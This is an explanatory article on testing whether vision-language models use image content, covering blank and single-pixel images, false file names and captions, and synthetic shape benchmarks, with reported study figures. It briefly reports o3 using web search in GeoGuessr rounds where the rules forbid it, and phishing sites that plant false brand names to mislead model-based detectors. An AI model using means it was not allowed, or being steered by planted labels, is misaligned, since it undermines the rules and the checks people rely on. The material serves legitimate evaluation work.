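A good reply to the first request would mention a tiny red image, but the red pixel makes up very little of the model's input. Anthropic's software pads it to a 28×28 patch, so it fills 1/784 of the patch, or 0.13%. If the padding were black, the pixel would raise the patch's average red value by 255/784, or about a third of one step on a 256-step scale. In one of OpenAI's 32×32 patches, it would be one of 1,024 pixels.

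A wrong colour is therefore weak evidence that a model can't see the image. A model that answers "black" or "white" may be describing the padding correctly, and Anthropic warns of errors on any image under 200 pixels. Nothing in the pixel or the padding could suggest a dog or a beach, so describing one is strong evidence that the model is making things up, though it doesn't show how the model treats ordinary photographs.

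The question about two images assumes that they differ, so it needs a control. The tester can send the red pixel twice and ask the same question. If the model again reports a difference, its answer about the original pair is weak evidence that it perceived one there.

### A randomly coloured square

A larger image is a fairer test of whether the model reads colour. A 400×400 square is well above Anthropic's 200-pixel warning threshold and small enough that Claude receives it at full size. It covers 15 × 15 = 225 patches, 196 of which contain only the colour.

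The tester needs eight colours that are hard to confuse. English has eleven basic colour terms, but the tester should leave out black, white and grey because a model might also report them for a picture that failed to load. That leaves red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. The shades should be typical. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested how six small open models name flat colours. On 111 strong, typical colours, the models agreed with human names 83–100% of the time. On a full set of 330, which included paler and in-between shades, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming only 64–83% of the time.

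A random number generator then picks one of the eight colours for each of ten trials, and colours can repeat. Each trial takes place in a new conversation. The question lists the eight colour names as possible answers, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether "crimson" counts as red. It also includes the option "I can't see an image".

A model that guesses is right one time in eight. The probability that it gets exactly k of the ten trials right is

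C(10, k) × (1/8)ᵏ × (7/8)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of ten. Adding up the values for k = 5 to 10 gives 0.0045, so a guesser gets five or more right only about 0.45% of the time. Its average is 1.25. A favourite answer does not help, because a model that always says "blue" is also right in one trial in eight on average. A model that names 83% of colours correctly, like the weakest of the six in the colour-naming study, would get five or more right 99.7% of the time.

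A pass shows that the image reached the model and that the model read its colour. It doesn't show that the model can perceive shapes, text, numbers or positions, and a short program that averages the pixels would pass too. The test is most useful just before a harder one. If a model passes it and then miscounts the legs in a picture of a dog sent the same way, a failed upload probably isn't the cause.

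The pattern of errors can also help identify what is wrong. If the model names the same colour every time, it probably isn't receiving the image or is ignoring it. If it calls red squares orange and gets the rest right, the problem is only in how it names colours.

### Black images in place of photographs

Hong and Quan tested how nine open models respond when a black image replaces a photograph. They asked each model the same 1,000 questions about photographs, taken from public benchmarks, which gave 9,000 model-question pairs. Each model answered every question twice, once with the photograph and once with a black image of the same size.

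The first measure is whether the black image registers. Hong and Quan wrote six statements such as "The image is completely black." and calculated how probable the model found each one, given the photograph and given the black image. The measure is the largest gain:

gain = max over a of [S(a | black image, Q) − S(a | photograph, Q)]

Here a is a statement, Q is the question and S is the statement's average log-probability per token. The image counts as registered if the gain is above 1.5, meaning that each token became, on average, about 4.5 times as probable.

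The second measure is how far the model's predictions depend on the image. At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token w. Hong and Quan compared these probabilities with and without the photograph, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(w | photograph) × log [P(w | photograph) / P(w | black image)]

D is zero if the photograph makes no difference. The researchers averaged D over the 30% of steps where it was largest and set the threshold at 1.0.

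The third measure is whether the model invents content or declines to answer when given the black image. A separate language model labelled each reply, and its labels were about 95% accurate in a manual check of 200 samples.

| Outcome, in Hong and Quan's terms | Black image registers | Predictions depend on the image | Reply to the black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Declines | 47.8% |
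| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Invents an answer | 28.1% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Hardly | Either | 18.6% |
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Either | 5.6% |

"Sycophancy" is an odd name for this outcome, since no user pressured the models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Detect Before You Leap*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B which condition, visible in the image, involves enlarged ventricles. With the correct scan, it answered "Hydrocephalus", a brain condition. With a black image, it still gave a diagnosis, this time "Dilated cardiomyopathy", a condition of the heart, which also has ventricles.

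On average, the nine models answered a question about a black image 46.6% of the time. This rate cannot be calculated from the four shares alone, because two of the classes mix answers and refusals. For example, the models declined to answer in 505 of the 1,672 pairs under "language shortcut".

The average hides enormous differences between models.

| Model | Correct with the photograph | Answered about the black image | Robust refusal | Visual sycophancy |
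|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 98.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 55.2% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 25.5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 8.1% | 71.8% |

Qwen3-VL-32B almost never answered a question about a black image, while Pixtral-12B nearly always did, yet their scores with the photographs were only nine points apart. Molmo2-4B also answered nearly every question about a black image, and its score with the photographs was within five points of Qwen3-VL-32B's. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do when a camera fails.

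Hong and Quan also conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more often. Their figures support this for Llama 3.2, whose 11-billion-parameter version gave answers for 45.8% of the black images and whose 90-billion-parameter version did so for 76.4%. But the large Qwen2.5-VL gave answers for fewer black images than the small one (40.4% compared with 45.8%), even though its "visual sycophancy" share was higher (40.1% compared with 25.5%). The larger model's predictions depended more on the image, which moved many of its invented answers out of the "language shortcut" class.

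"Perceptual blindness" is a misleading label too. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of these cases, but a simple classifier trained on each model's internal activations, including Molmo's, could tell black images from photographs at least 99% of the time. The black image evidently reached Molmo's language model without making it much more likely to describe the image as black.

The split between "visual sycophancy" and "language shortcut" depends on the threshold for D. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the sycophancy share from 35.8% to 14.7%. The plain count of answers does not depend on any threshold, so it is safer to quote.

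Two people who did not know the labels also read 150 pairs of replies. They agreed on 25 replies from the "visual sycophancy" class, and 20 of these were direct answers with no hint that the image was blank.

Earlier versions of the study put "visual sycophancy" at 75.9% and refusals at zero, and those figures may still circulate. The old method counted a reply as a fabrication if the model assigned it a higher probability than a fixed refusal sentence. But a model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own reply, even when that reply is a refusal, so the method labelled 4,299 refusals as fabrications. Hong and Quan corrected the error and withdrew the claims that rested on it.

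A tester who tries only one kind of empty image, such as a black one, may misjudge how a model handles empty images in general. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered about 40.4% of the black images but only 9.4% of the noise images, while the 7-billion-parameter version answered about 45.8% of the black images and 67.9% of the noise images.

### Screening out blank images before the model answers

Software can catch many blank images without relying on the model. Miah and colleagues built a detector that either releases a model's answer or replaces it with a refusal. Its first stage uses only the pixels. It converts the image to greyscale and flags it if the brightness hardly varies (a standard deviation of 10.78 or less) or if all parts of the image vary by nearly the same amount. Later stages use a separate image-text model and the vision-language model's own assessment to check whether the picture fits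 the question.

The test set has 19,004 records from ten benchmarks. Each question appears four times: once with its own image, twice with unrelated images and once with a blank one. The first stage caught all 4,751 blanks and wrongly flagged 120 of the 14,253 real images, or 0.8%.

The detector caught every blank image easily because they are all black, and a black image has a standard deviation of zero. Miah and colleagues call the category "blank/noise", but it contains no noise, so the result doesn't show that the detector would catch noise. Microscope images accounted for 52 of the false alarms and scanned documents for 24, because a faint slide or a nearly empty page also has little contrast. In a clinic, such a filter could block a real but pale image.

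The filter takes about 15 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the model's answer. The detector treats a missing image as a black one, so it also covers failed uploads.

A filter like this would also reject a coloured square before the tester saw the model's answer, because the square's brightness doesn't vary. A tester who gets refusals from a finished product should repeat the test through the developer interface before concluding anything about the model.

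### Prompts that assume there is something to see

The wording of the prompt can cause much of the failure. In *GPT 4 Vision With Blank Page Creates Weird Results*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, vikramsnarayan described sending GPT-4o a blank page and getting nonsense back. The prompt asked for an accurate transcription "with appropriate headings", which assumes that the page has text. Other users suggested telling the model to reply "blank image" or "no text detected" for such pages. The post is a single example, with one page and one model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

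Miah and colleagues' basic prompt told the models to answer directly from the image without explanation, and to give only a letter if the question was multiple-choice. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 expressed no doubt for 97% of the blank and unrelated images, and Claude Opus 4.8 for 76%. When the prompt instead asked the models to classify the image before answering, GPT-5.4 accepted only 24% of these images as relevant and Claude Opus 4.8 only 15%.

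Multiple-choice questions need an option to decline, and its wording matters. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) showed five small open models a plain grey image with a red box drawn on it and asked what object was in the box, offering four choices. With no way to decline, the models scored 24–30%, about the 25% expected by chance. Three of them still stated an average confidence of 90% or more.

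The researchers then added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and the models chose it for 85–100% of the grey images. When the option was worded "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B's rate fell from 85% to 45%, while the other four models stayed at 99% or above.

Yes-or-no questions work badly with blank images. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was, say, a dog, the five models answered "No" almost every time, and four of them hardly ever used the option to decline. "No" is arguably true of an empty box, so it can't show whether the model noticed that the picture was blank. Open questions such as "What is in the box?" are better.

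Giving models the option to call a question unanswerable also changes what the test measures. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, asked 11 models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying photographs. When the models simply had to answer, the eight open ones declined 11.4% of the time and the three closed ones 16.3%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly said no 78.0% of the time and the closed models 94.9%. But the open models also called 22.8% of the answerable questions unanswerable, and the closed models 31.6%.

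These were ordinary photographs with a detail missing, and a missing detail is harder to notice than a blank page. The result still suggests running a blank-image test twice, once with the plain question and once with an option to decline. The plain question is closer to what happens when a user sends the wrong file, while adding the option to decline shows whether the model can recognise the problem when prompted.

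### Faults in the file

A file that looks blank may not be blank. A scan of an empty page contains paper grain, shadows and sometimes print showing through from the back. The tester can check by counting the distinct colours in the file. A blank page made by software should have exactly one.

Transparency causes the opposite problem. A PNG file can mark pixels as transparent, and many programs display them as white. Software that discards the transparency may turn them black, which would make black text on a transparent page disappear. The model would then be right to report an empty page. Saving the image without a transparency channel avoids this, and the two one-pixel files in Anthropic's code have no such channel.

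JPEG compression can add marks that the tester did not draw, such as faint speckles around sharp edges. Anthropic warns that these artefacts can hurt performance, especially after several rounds of compression. PNG files keep every pixel unchanged, but a chat application may convert them before sending. A noise image should also be small enough not to be resized, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and brings the image closer to plain grey.

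A model can also describe a patterned image as blank. In the OpenAI forum thread *What happens when you ask LLMs what they see*, a user reported sending several models a black-and-white checkerboard aligned with the grid of patches. GPT-4.1 recognised it. GPT-4.1 mini described a cartoon dog and, in another run, a person holding a plant. GPT-4.1 nano described a cat, a figure with a star and someone at a desk. GPT-5 mini called the image almost entirely white, and GPT-5 nano called it completely black.

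The user's explanation, that each patch on its own contains nothing to see, is doubtful. The post gives the grid as 16×16. If that means 16-pixel squares, each 32-pixel patch that OpenAI lists for the small models would hold four squares. OpenAI counts GPT-4.1's images in 512-pixel tiles instead, so the pattern may not have lined up with any division of the image in that model, the only one that recognised it. A handful of replies to one picture are too few to establish the cause or a failure rate.

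The GPT-5 replies point to a gap in tests that use only blank images, which a model could pass by calling everything blank. In Fauzan and Surya's experiment, SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear to decide" for every grey image, but also for 96% of the clear photographs. Testers should therefore mix blank images at random with pictures that have obvious content, and credit a model for reporting a blank only if it also describes the other pictures correctly.

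## Giving the picture a false file name, false metadata or a false caption

A tester can also leave the picture intact and add a false label. For example, the tester might name a photograph of a cat "dog.jpg" and ask which animal it shows. If the model answers "dog", it has relied on the file name. If it answers "cat", it seems to have used the picture. But a model that never received the file name would also answer "cat", so the tester first has to check whether the model receives the label.

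### Does the label reach the model?

A false file name sent through a programming interface probably tests nothing, because Claude doesn't receive image metadata and OpenAI's models don't process file names. In Anthropic's sample code for sending a picture as encoded data, the request has no field for a file name. If a model doesn't receive the name "dog.jpg" and correctly identifies the picture as a cat, its answer doesn't show that it can resist a false label.

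Chat applications are more complicated because a picture can reach the model by two routes. The first is ordinary image input, where the model doesn't process file names or metadata either, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*. The second is code. ChatGPT can write and run Python on files available to the session, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. Such code can read a file's name and metadata. In the forum thread *Huge escalation in input tokens when using code_interpreter*, a user shows model-written code opening an image by its path, "/mnt/data/1.png". Claude has a similar route. Anthropic says developers can upload images into its Python environment, and the programmer Simon Willison describes a container in the Claude app where the model can run commands and read files.

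An image's file name and metadata may not survive the upload. In the thread *Filenames in code interpreter's assistant api*, developers found that OpenAI's system had replaced their file names with random identifiers. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user described uploading a PNG that carried a record of its origin. The copy inside the chat appeared to contain only the header, the pixels and the end marker. Yet in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could read location tags in pictures a user had given it. These are individual reports about different products and file types, so testers need to check the application they are using.

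Random codes work well for checking whether a label can reach the model. The tester names the file something like "QX7-plover-31.jpg", puts a different code in the metadata, and asks the application to report both, using Python if it can. A model can't guess a random code, so a correct reply proves that the label can reach it. A wrong reply is weaker evidence, because the model may not have run Python. Even if the model reports both codes correctly, it may not read the file name in the real test unless something prompts it to.

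Writing the label into the prompt, for example "File name: dog.jpg", is simpler because the model certainly receives the prompt. Anthropic recommends introducing each of several images with a short text label such as "Image 1:", so a label in that position looks ordinary. The model also receives words drawn in the picture itself, such as a subject's name on a counterfactual image, because they are part of the image's pixels.

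Accurate labels can spoil other tests. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical image questions, says that file names, alt text and file paths can leak a diagnosis to a model, and recommends removing them.

### Crossing the pictures with the names

The tester needs photographs of both cats and dogs, because a model that always answers "cat" would pass a test that used only a single mislabelled photograph of a cat. The tester shows each photograph under three names, "cat.jpg", "dog.jpg" and a neutral name such as "image1.jpg", and starts a new conversation each time.

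The table gives made-up results for three models. Each figure is the share of trials in which the model answers "cat".

| Picture | Name in the prompt | Model that uses only the picture | Model that uses only the name | Model that mixes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat.jpg | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cat | image1.jpg | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Cat | dog.jpg | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Dog | cat.jpg | 0% | 100% | 40% |
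| Dog | image1.jpg | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Dog | dog.jpg | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two subtractions summarise the results:

picture effect = share of "cat" answers for cat pictures − share for dog pictures

name effect = share of "cat" answers under "cat.jpg" − share under "dog.jpg"

The mixed model answers "cat" an average of 85% of the time for cat pictures and 15% for dog pictures, so the picture effect is 70 points. The averages are 70% for the cat name and 30% for the dog name, so the name effect is 40 points. The model that uses only the picture has a picture effect of 100 points and a name effect of 0, and the model that uses only the name has the reverse. Both effects are zero for a model that always answers "cat".

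The neutral file name shows how the model performs when the name gives no hint about the image. This comparison matters because extra material can change answers whatever its content. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports a test of this in which pictures were added to a text task. Thirteen models had to decide from the text alone whether a phrase in each of 200 sentences was literal or figurative. Adding a picture of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a picture of the wrong reading changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction the pictures suggested. Someone who had tested only the misleading pictures might have concluded that the models were following what the pictures showed.

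### A GeoGuessr match with false coordinates

The best-known test with false metadata used GeoGuessr, a game that shows players a random place in Google Street View and gives them more points the closer they guess to its location. In April 2025, o3 was surprisingly good at locating ordinary photographs, and some people suspected it was reading the GPS coordinates that phones store in a photograph's metadata. Sam Patterson, who holds the game's Master I rank, played five rounds against o3.

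o3 won by 23,179 points to 22,054. It named all five countries correctly and twice came within a few hundred metres, according to Patterson's post, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes. o3's guess was closer in only two of the rounds, as Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, points out, but it gained enough in those two to win.

Patterson also planted false GPS coordinates in the pictures' metadata and reminded o3 to read the tags with Python. The model found that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo". It suggested that the metadata was fake or out of date, and still located the pictures correctly.

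This test meets the condition that the label must reach the model, because o3's output included the false coordinates. But the test was easy, because the reminder drew attention to the metadata and the gist of a scene is enough to tell the Andes from Bangkok. Coordinates in a neighbouring country, or in the next town, would have been much harder to reject. Patterson's conclusion that false metadata doesn't mislead the model is therefore well supported only for large errors.

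Critics also objected that o3 had searched the web in two of the rounds, which the game's rules forbid. In the Austrian round, it read a taxi firm's web address on a car's rear window and looked up where the firm was based. Patterson thought this search had probably helped, and that the one in the Irish round had mattered less. He then reran both rounds without search, and o3's guesses were nearly identical.

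The objection was fair under the rules, but it is only weak evidence that o3 wasn't using the picture, because the model had to read the address on the taxi before it could look it up.

Willison had earlier given o3 a photograph he took in El Granada, California. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its second was the El Granada area. Willison concluded that o3 hadn't read the coordinates in the file, because its first guess would then have been right.

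Five rounds are too few to show how well o3 locates photographs in general. *The famous O3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* describes a later test of 200 photographs, in which half of o3's guesses with a basic prompt were more than 83 km off.

### How often false text changes the answer

Most controlled studies put the false information in the prompt. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with one of three kinds of text: a description that supported the correct answer, a similar one that supported a wrong answer, or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the models that the text could contain errors.

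They also calculated how often each model preferred the text. They took the questions on which a model gave one answer from the picture alone and another from the text alone, then checked which answer it gave when it had both:

text preference = text answers / (text answers + picture answers)

The table shows four of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Photographs, no added text | Photographs, false text | Text preference | Documents, no added text | Documents, false text |
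|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 90.5% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 53.6% | 10.0% |

A model's score without added text doesn't predict how well it resists false text. Qwen2-VL had the best score of the four on photographs without added text, but its score fell by 35 points with false text, while Claude Sonnet's didn't fall. Unrelated text did little harm on the photographs. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score hardly changed, and Qwen2-VL's fell by less than two points.

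Deng and colleagues also tested a case in which someone has a motive to mislabel the picture. A phishing site can put a false brand name in its code to fool software that identifies the brand from the code and a screenshot. Adding such names reduced the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 89–90%.

Blunter hints can have larger effects. Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, asked twelve open models questions from nine standard datasets, then asked again with a false hint such as "The true answer is", followed by a wrong option. Their measure is

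share overturned = answers that changed from right to wrong / answers that were right at first

A single hint overturned 65% of the correct answers. Dang and colleagues then built a benchmark from questions on which the hints had misled at least six of the twelve models. On this benchmark, direct hints overturned 67% of correct answers on average. Indirect hints, such as a remark that blue buses are rare in cities, overturned 81%. Because the researchers chose questions on which models were easy to mislead, the last two figures don't describe ordinary questions.

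The 65% also doesn't measure vision alone. "The true answer is" sounds like an answer key, and a model may defer to it without reading the picture any differently. Some answers would also have changed without a hint. When the researchers asked the most misleading questions 20 times each, with the same wording, the most common answer came up less than about 62% of the time for nearly half of them. Asking each question again without the hint would show how many correct answers change anyway.

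### Separating the pull of the text from other effects

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, includes a control of this kind. In each of its 240 cases, a radiologist confirmed one finding in the X-ray and chose a plausible wrong one. Ten models picked a finding from a list of twelve, first using the X-ray alone and then with one added item: the reason for the scan, an earlier report, a preliminary note, an earlier X-ray or an arrow drawn on the image. Each item came in a reliable version and a misleading one.

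The table covers only cases that a model had got right from the X-ray alone. The figures are averages across the ten models.

| Added material | Switched to a wrong answer, reliable version | Switched to a wrong answer, misleading version | Misleading switches that chose the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
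| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Even genuine material often disrupted a correct answer. The misleading reason for the scan changed 45.6% of the answers and a genuine one changed 31.3%, so the false content may account for only about 14 points. For the preliminary note, the difference is about 65 points. The two differences are only roughly comparable, because the reliable note came from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray and so contained the answer, while a genuine reason for a scan may suggest a different finding.

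The last column separates models that adopted the suggested finding from models that switched to other answers. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the eleven wrong findings, about 9% would have matched the suggestion. Of all the switched answers, 74.6% matched it when the material was text and 17.6% when it was visual. The gap may be partly because a sentence can name a finding, while an arrow can only mark a location.

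Another complication is that false text often supports the answer a model would have given anyway. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 499 ordinary photographs and 499 AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and the accompanying texts. For the AI-generated pictures, the false text described what people would normally expect to see.

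GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions about strange pictures correctly with no text, but only 7.9% with this false text, a drop of about 18 points. With the false text, 92.0% of its answers agreed with the text. This doesn't mean the text almost entirely replaced the picture, because GPT-5.1 would have got many of these questions wrong anyway.

Accurate text also lowered GPT-5.1's score, to 17.8%. A model that simply followed the text should have scored close to 100%. Lai and Huang acknowledge that nobody has separately checked the accurate texts, so some may not have contained the answer.

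The results for ordinary photographs are easier to interpret, because the false text contradicted both the picture and the usual answer. GPT-5.1's score fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with the false text, a drop that its language prior can't easily explain.

On the strange pictures, the other five models did better with false text than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. Lai and Huang suggest that even false text can help a model work out what a picture shows. For instance, a false sentence may still reveal which detail the question is about. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt with text also included an instruction to give priority to the picture.

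### Wording, warnings and timing

The effect of a false caption depends heavily on which model writes it. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o rewrite the false text for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. With a milder version of Gemini's original text, GPT-5.1 scored 48.3%. A figure like 7.9% therefore applies only to one model with one style of text.

Telling a model to focus on the picture helps little. In Deng and colleagues' study, replacing "focus on the text" with "focus on the image" lowered Qwen2-VL's average text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Dang and colleagues tried several warnings about misleading content, but the misleading hints still overturned about 70% of correct answers on their benchmark.

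An explicit rule for conflicts between image and text worked better. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the misleading preliminary notes for 73 cases that it had got right from the X-ray alone. With the ordinary prompt, it switched to a wrong answer in 76.7% of them. Calling the X-ray the primary evidence made almost no difference (75.3%), but telling the model to prefer the X-ray when the two disagreed lowered the figure to 41.1%.

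Phi-3.5, a small open model, relied more on the text when the text came before the picture. A tester should therefore keep the label in the same place in every trial.

Withholding the text at first can also help. Lai and Huang split the task into two calls. In the first, the model described the picture without seeing the text. In the second, it answered using its description and the text. GPT-5.1's score on the strange pictures with false text rose from 7.9% to 84.2%. When the model could also see the text during the first call, it scored 63.7%, so most of the gain came from splitting the task. But Kimi K2.5 did better when it saw the text from the start.

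Further training can also reduce the problem. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with correct text and some with false or unrelated text. The model's accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, but its accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%.

### Why the picture must be unmistakable

Following a label is often sensible. A person who sees a blurred photograph called "dog.jpg" has good reason to think that it shows a dog, because most file names are accurate. If cats and dogs are equally common, and the picture and the label are independent pieces of evidence, the odds multiply:

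odds of a cat = odds from the picture × odds from the label

Suppose that labels are right 19 times out of 20, so the name "dog.jpg" makes the odds of a cat 1 to 19. If a blurred picture favours a cat by 2 to 1, the combined odds are 2 to 19. The animal then has about a 90% chance of being a dog, so "dog" is the sensible answer. If a clear picture favours a cat by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds are about 526 to 1 for a cat, so the sensible answer is "cat" despite the label.

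Deng and colleagues measured each model's certainty with the picture alone and with the text alone. When certainty was high for one and low for the other, the models tended to follow the one with high certainty. When it was low for both, they often gave an answer that matched neither.

This makes the X-ray results harder to interpret. From the X-rays alone, the ten models averaged about 24% accuracy, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Llama 3.2 got 20 of the 240 cases right, the number expected from random guessing, so when it later switched from correct answers, it may only have been dropping lucky guesses. With the reliable preliminary notes, the ten models averaged 66.2%. If notes are usually accurate, a model that reads X-rays this badly does better by trusting them. The prompt also asked for "the most likely finding", not for what the X-ray alone showed.

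The X-rays weren't always clear to experts either. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the cases, confirmed the target finding in 43, and had doubts or objections about the other eight.

Following the note could still be a serious fault in a clinic. If doctors want an independent reading of an X-ray, a system that repeats the note gives them false reassurance. But the results don't show that the models would also follow a false label on a picture they could read easily.

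To test whether a model follows a false label over a clear picture, a tester should choose pictures that the model names correctly nearly every time under a neutral file name. The question should ask what the picture shows, so that following the label isn't a reasonable way to answer it. If a false file name then leads the model to call an obvious cat a dog, the error can't be blamed on an unclear picture. The tester can also blur the same photograph in steps, as Barua and colleagues did, to check that the model follows the label more only when the animal becomes hard to recognise. Ambiguous figures such as the duck-rabbit are unsuitable because a label can reasonably determine which of the two readings the model reports.

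## Drawing or editing images so that a guess gives the wrong answer

A tester can also keep the words neutral and use a picture that makes guessing fail. The tester can make the correct answer random, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether two circles in a drawing touch, or make it contradict the language prior, for example by adding a fifth leg to a picture of a dog.

When a fair coin flip decides which of two answers is correct, a model that ignores the image scores 50% on average, whatever it knows about the world. On counterfactual images, a model that answers from prior knowledge scores 0%. This makes the failure easier to spot, but the tester still has to show that the model could have made out the altered detail.

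Whether drawing or editing images, the tester should make pairs that differ in only one thing and score each pair together. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. If every "yes" picture has a matching "no" picture, and a pair earns credit only when both answers are right, that model scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

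### A test with two circles

A short program can generate the whole test.

1. Draw two filled circles of the same size on a white 800×800 square. Vary their diameter between a seventh and a quarter of the width, and vary their position and direction.
2. Toss a coin to decide whether the circles overlap or lie apart. Then pick the size of the overlap or gap at random, from 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% of the diameter. Leave out circles that meet at a single point, because they touch without overlapping, and rounding to whole pixels can open a gap between them.
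3. Save each picture as a PNG file with a random name, and keep the answers in a separate file.
4. Ask about each picture in two new conversations, with wordings that have opposite answers, such as "Do the two circles touch?" and "Is there a gap between the two circles?"
5. Plot the accuracy for each distance, with overlaps on the left and gaps on the right.

The smallest gap must survive any resizing. Here it is about 6 pixels wide, or a fifth of one of Claude's 28-pixel patches.

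A model that sees the circles clearly scores close to 100% at every distance. A model with blurry vision does well at the edges of the plot and worse towards the middle. A model that ignores the picture gives a flat line on each side. For instance, if it always answers "touching", it scores 100% on the left and 0% on the right.

### The 2024 shape tests

In the best-known test of this kind, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (*Vision language models are blind*, 2024) tested four models on seven simple tasks, one of which used both circles and pentagons. The table shows three of the models.

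| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two line plots | 33% | 42% | 67% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 76% | 94% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 41% | 20% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 20% | 24% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 56% | 87% | 92% |
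| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 40% | 39% | 74% |
| Count the single-colour paths between two stations | 33% | 53% | 53% | 58% |

The four models averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for random guessing. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

The two-circle task shows why a test needs equal numbers of each answer. The circles were apart at ten of the 16 distances used, so a model that leaned towards "no" had an advantage. The researchers published the accuracy at each distance, and the last column uses those figures to give the two kinds of picture equal weight, leaving out circles that just touch.

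| Model | Overlapping | Apart | Published score | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 68% | 75.9% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 95% | 93.6% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98% | 83% | 86.5% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 98% | 90.8% | 88% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Sonnet in the published scores, but the order reverses with equal weight.

GPT-4o's accuracy at different distances also shows that it was using the pictures. When the gap between the circles was 5% of their diameter, it was right only 18% of the time, so it must have answered "yes" to most of these pictures. Its accuracy rose to 51% at a gap of 15%, 67% at 25% and 96% at 50%. A model that couldn't see the circles would not improve as the gap widened. GPT-4o had trouble with small gaps and tended to answer "yes" when unsure.

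Models can guess even when a program draws the pictures. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the Olympic logo, which the drawings resembled. Each picture had between five and nine circles, so a model that always answered "five" would score 20%, almost exactly Gemini's score. Testers should therefore look at the wrong answers as well as the score.

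Newer models do much better on this benchmark. In a table that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published with Qwen3.5-27B in 2026, GPT-5-mini scores 75.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 85.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scores 96.9%. The claim that models can't do these tasks is out of date. Part of the gain may come from training on similar drawings, since developers can generate any number of them. Testing models on new drawings rules out memorised answers but doesn't rule out this kind of practice.

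High scores on these shapes don't carry over to every simple visual task. BabyVision is a set of basic visual puzzles that require little language, and Qwen3.5-27B scores only 44.6% or 34.8% on it, depending on the setup. A table from Alibaba Cloud lists BabyVision scores of 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Altered animals, logos and boards

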